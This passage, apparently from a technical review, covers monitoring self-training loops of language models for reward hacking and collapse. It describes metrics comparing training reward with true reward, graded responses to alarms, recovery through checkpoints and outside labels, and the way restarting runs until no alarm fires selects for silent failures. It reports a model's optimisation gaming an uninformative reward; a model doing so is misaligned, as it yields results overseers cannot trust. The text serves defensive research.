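A developer with some true grades can measure how much less informative a signal has become. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window of outputs. The correlation should be near 1 in a healthy run and drift towards 0 or below as the training reward becomes less informative. It is undefined once every output in the window earns the same reward, which can happen when votes become unanimous.

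The paper's second measure avoids that problem by comparing gains since the start:

gap = gain in training reward − α × gain in true reward

α is the usual ratio of reward gain to accuracy gain, estimated from the first tenth of training. If the training reward initially rises by 2 points for each point of accuracy, α is 2. A later accuracy gain of 4 points would then predict a reward gain of 8, so an actual reward gain of 20 leaves a gap of 12 points. The method assumes that the reward was still trustworthy during that first tenth.

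### Choices after an alarm

A developer can match the response to the strength of the alarm. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes software for coordinating AI agents. At medium risk, the software logs a warning and changes the judge model. At high risk, it discards the evaluation round and repeats it with new judges. In a self-training loop, one weak signal could trigger an audit while training continues, and a sudden change in several signals could pause training until an audit is done.

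Pausing loses some time, but continuing can make the model impossible to repair. Wang could not revive agents that had collapsed under the prediction reward, even by training them for 120 more steps, gradually removing the reward, or switching off the harmful scaling. Removing the reward before the decline began prevented a collapse. Entropy rose again in the collapsed agents while success stayed at zero, so a signal's return to normal is not a good reason to resume. Collapse isn't always permanent, though. In a run with a different training method, a larger model scored zero on three early evaluations and later reached a 72% success rate.

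Yu and colleagues suggest why recovery is difficult. In the run where accuracy fell to 0.2%, nearly every attempt failed, so most updates carried little training signal. A majority-vote loop has a similar problem once its attempts are unanimous, because every reward then equals the group average and the vote no longer changes the model.

If an audit confirms a decline, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best result on new or held-out questions, even if a later one has a higher internal score. Acting early helps because late checkpoints in the silent collapse study recovered poorly when real text was scarce. The information-gain stopping rule could be another low-compute trigger for such an audit.

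Repeating the same loop from the same checkpoint will often produce the same failure, and the best-supported change is to add outside information. Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented their model's collapse by also training it on the correct answers to 500 pairs of questions. Disagreement between paraphrases still fell to 4.4%, and accuracy was 82.3%, close to the original 84.2%. Where labels are unavailable, He and colleagues recommend tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as number puzzles. In their early results, rewards based on such checks led to steady improvement without the usual collapse.

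Changing the update may also help. Ye and colleagues kept the vote but stopped the update from directly raising the probability of the final answer's tokens, so the update acted mainly on the reasoning. Training stayed stable for ten passes, and accuracy was close to that of training on true answers. A bonus for rare answers is less promising. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found that such a bonus prevented collapse but lowered single-attempt accuracy, and proved that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority.

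Restarting training until a run sets off no alarms is a form of optimising against them. Suppose 60% of runs are healthy, 30% fail and set off an alarm, and 10% fail without setting one off. If a developer discards every run that sets off an alarm, the run they keep will be a silent failure one time in seven. The final checkpoint therefore needs an audit on new questions even if its run never set off an alarm.
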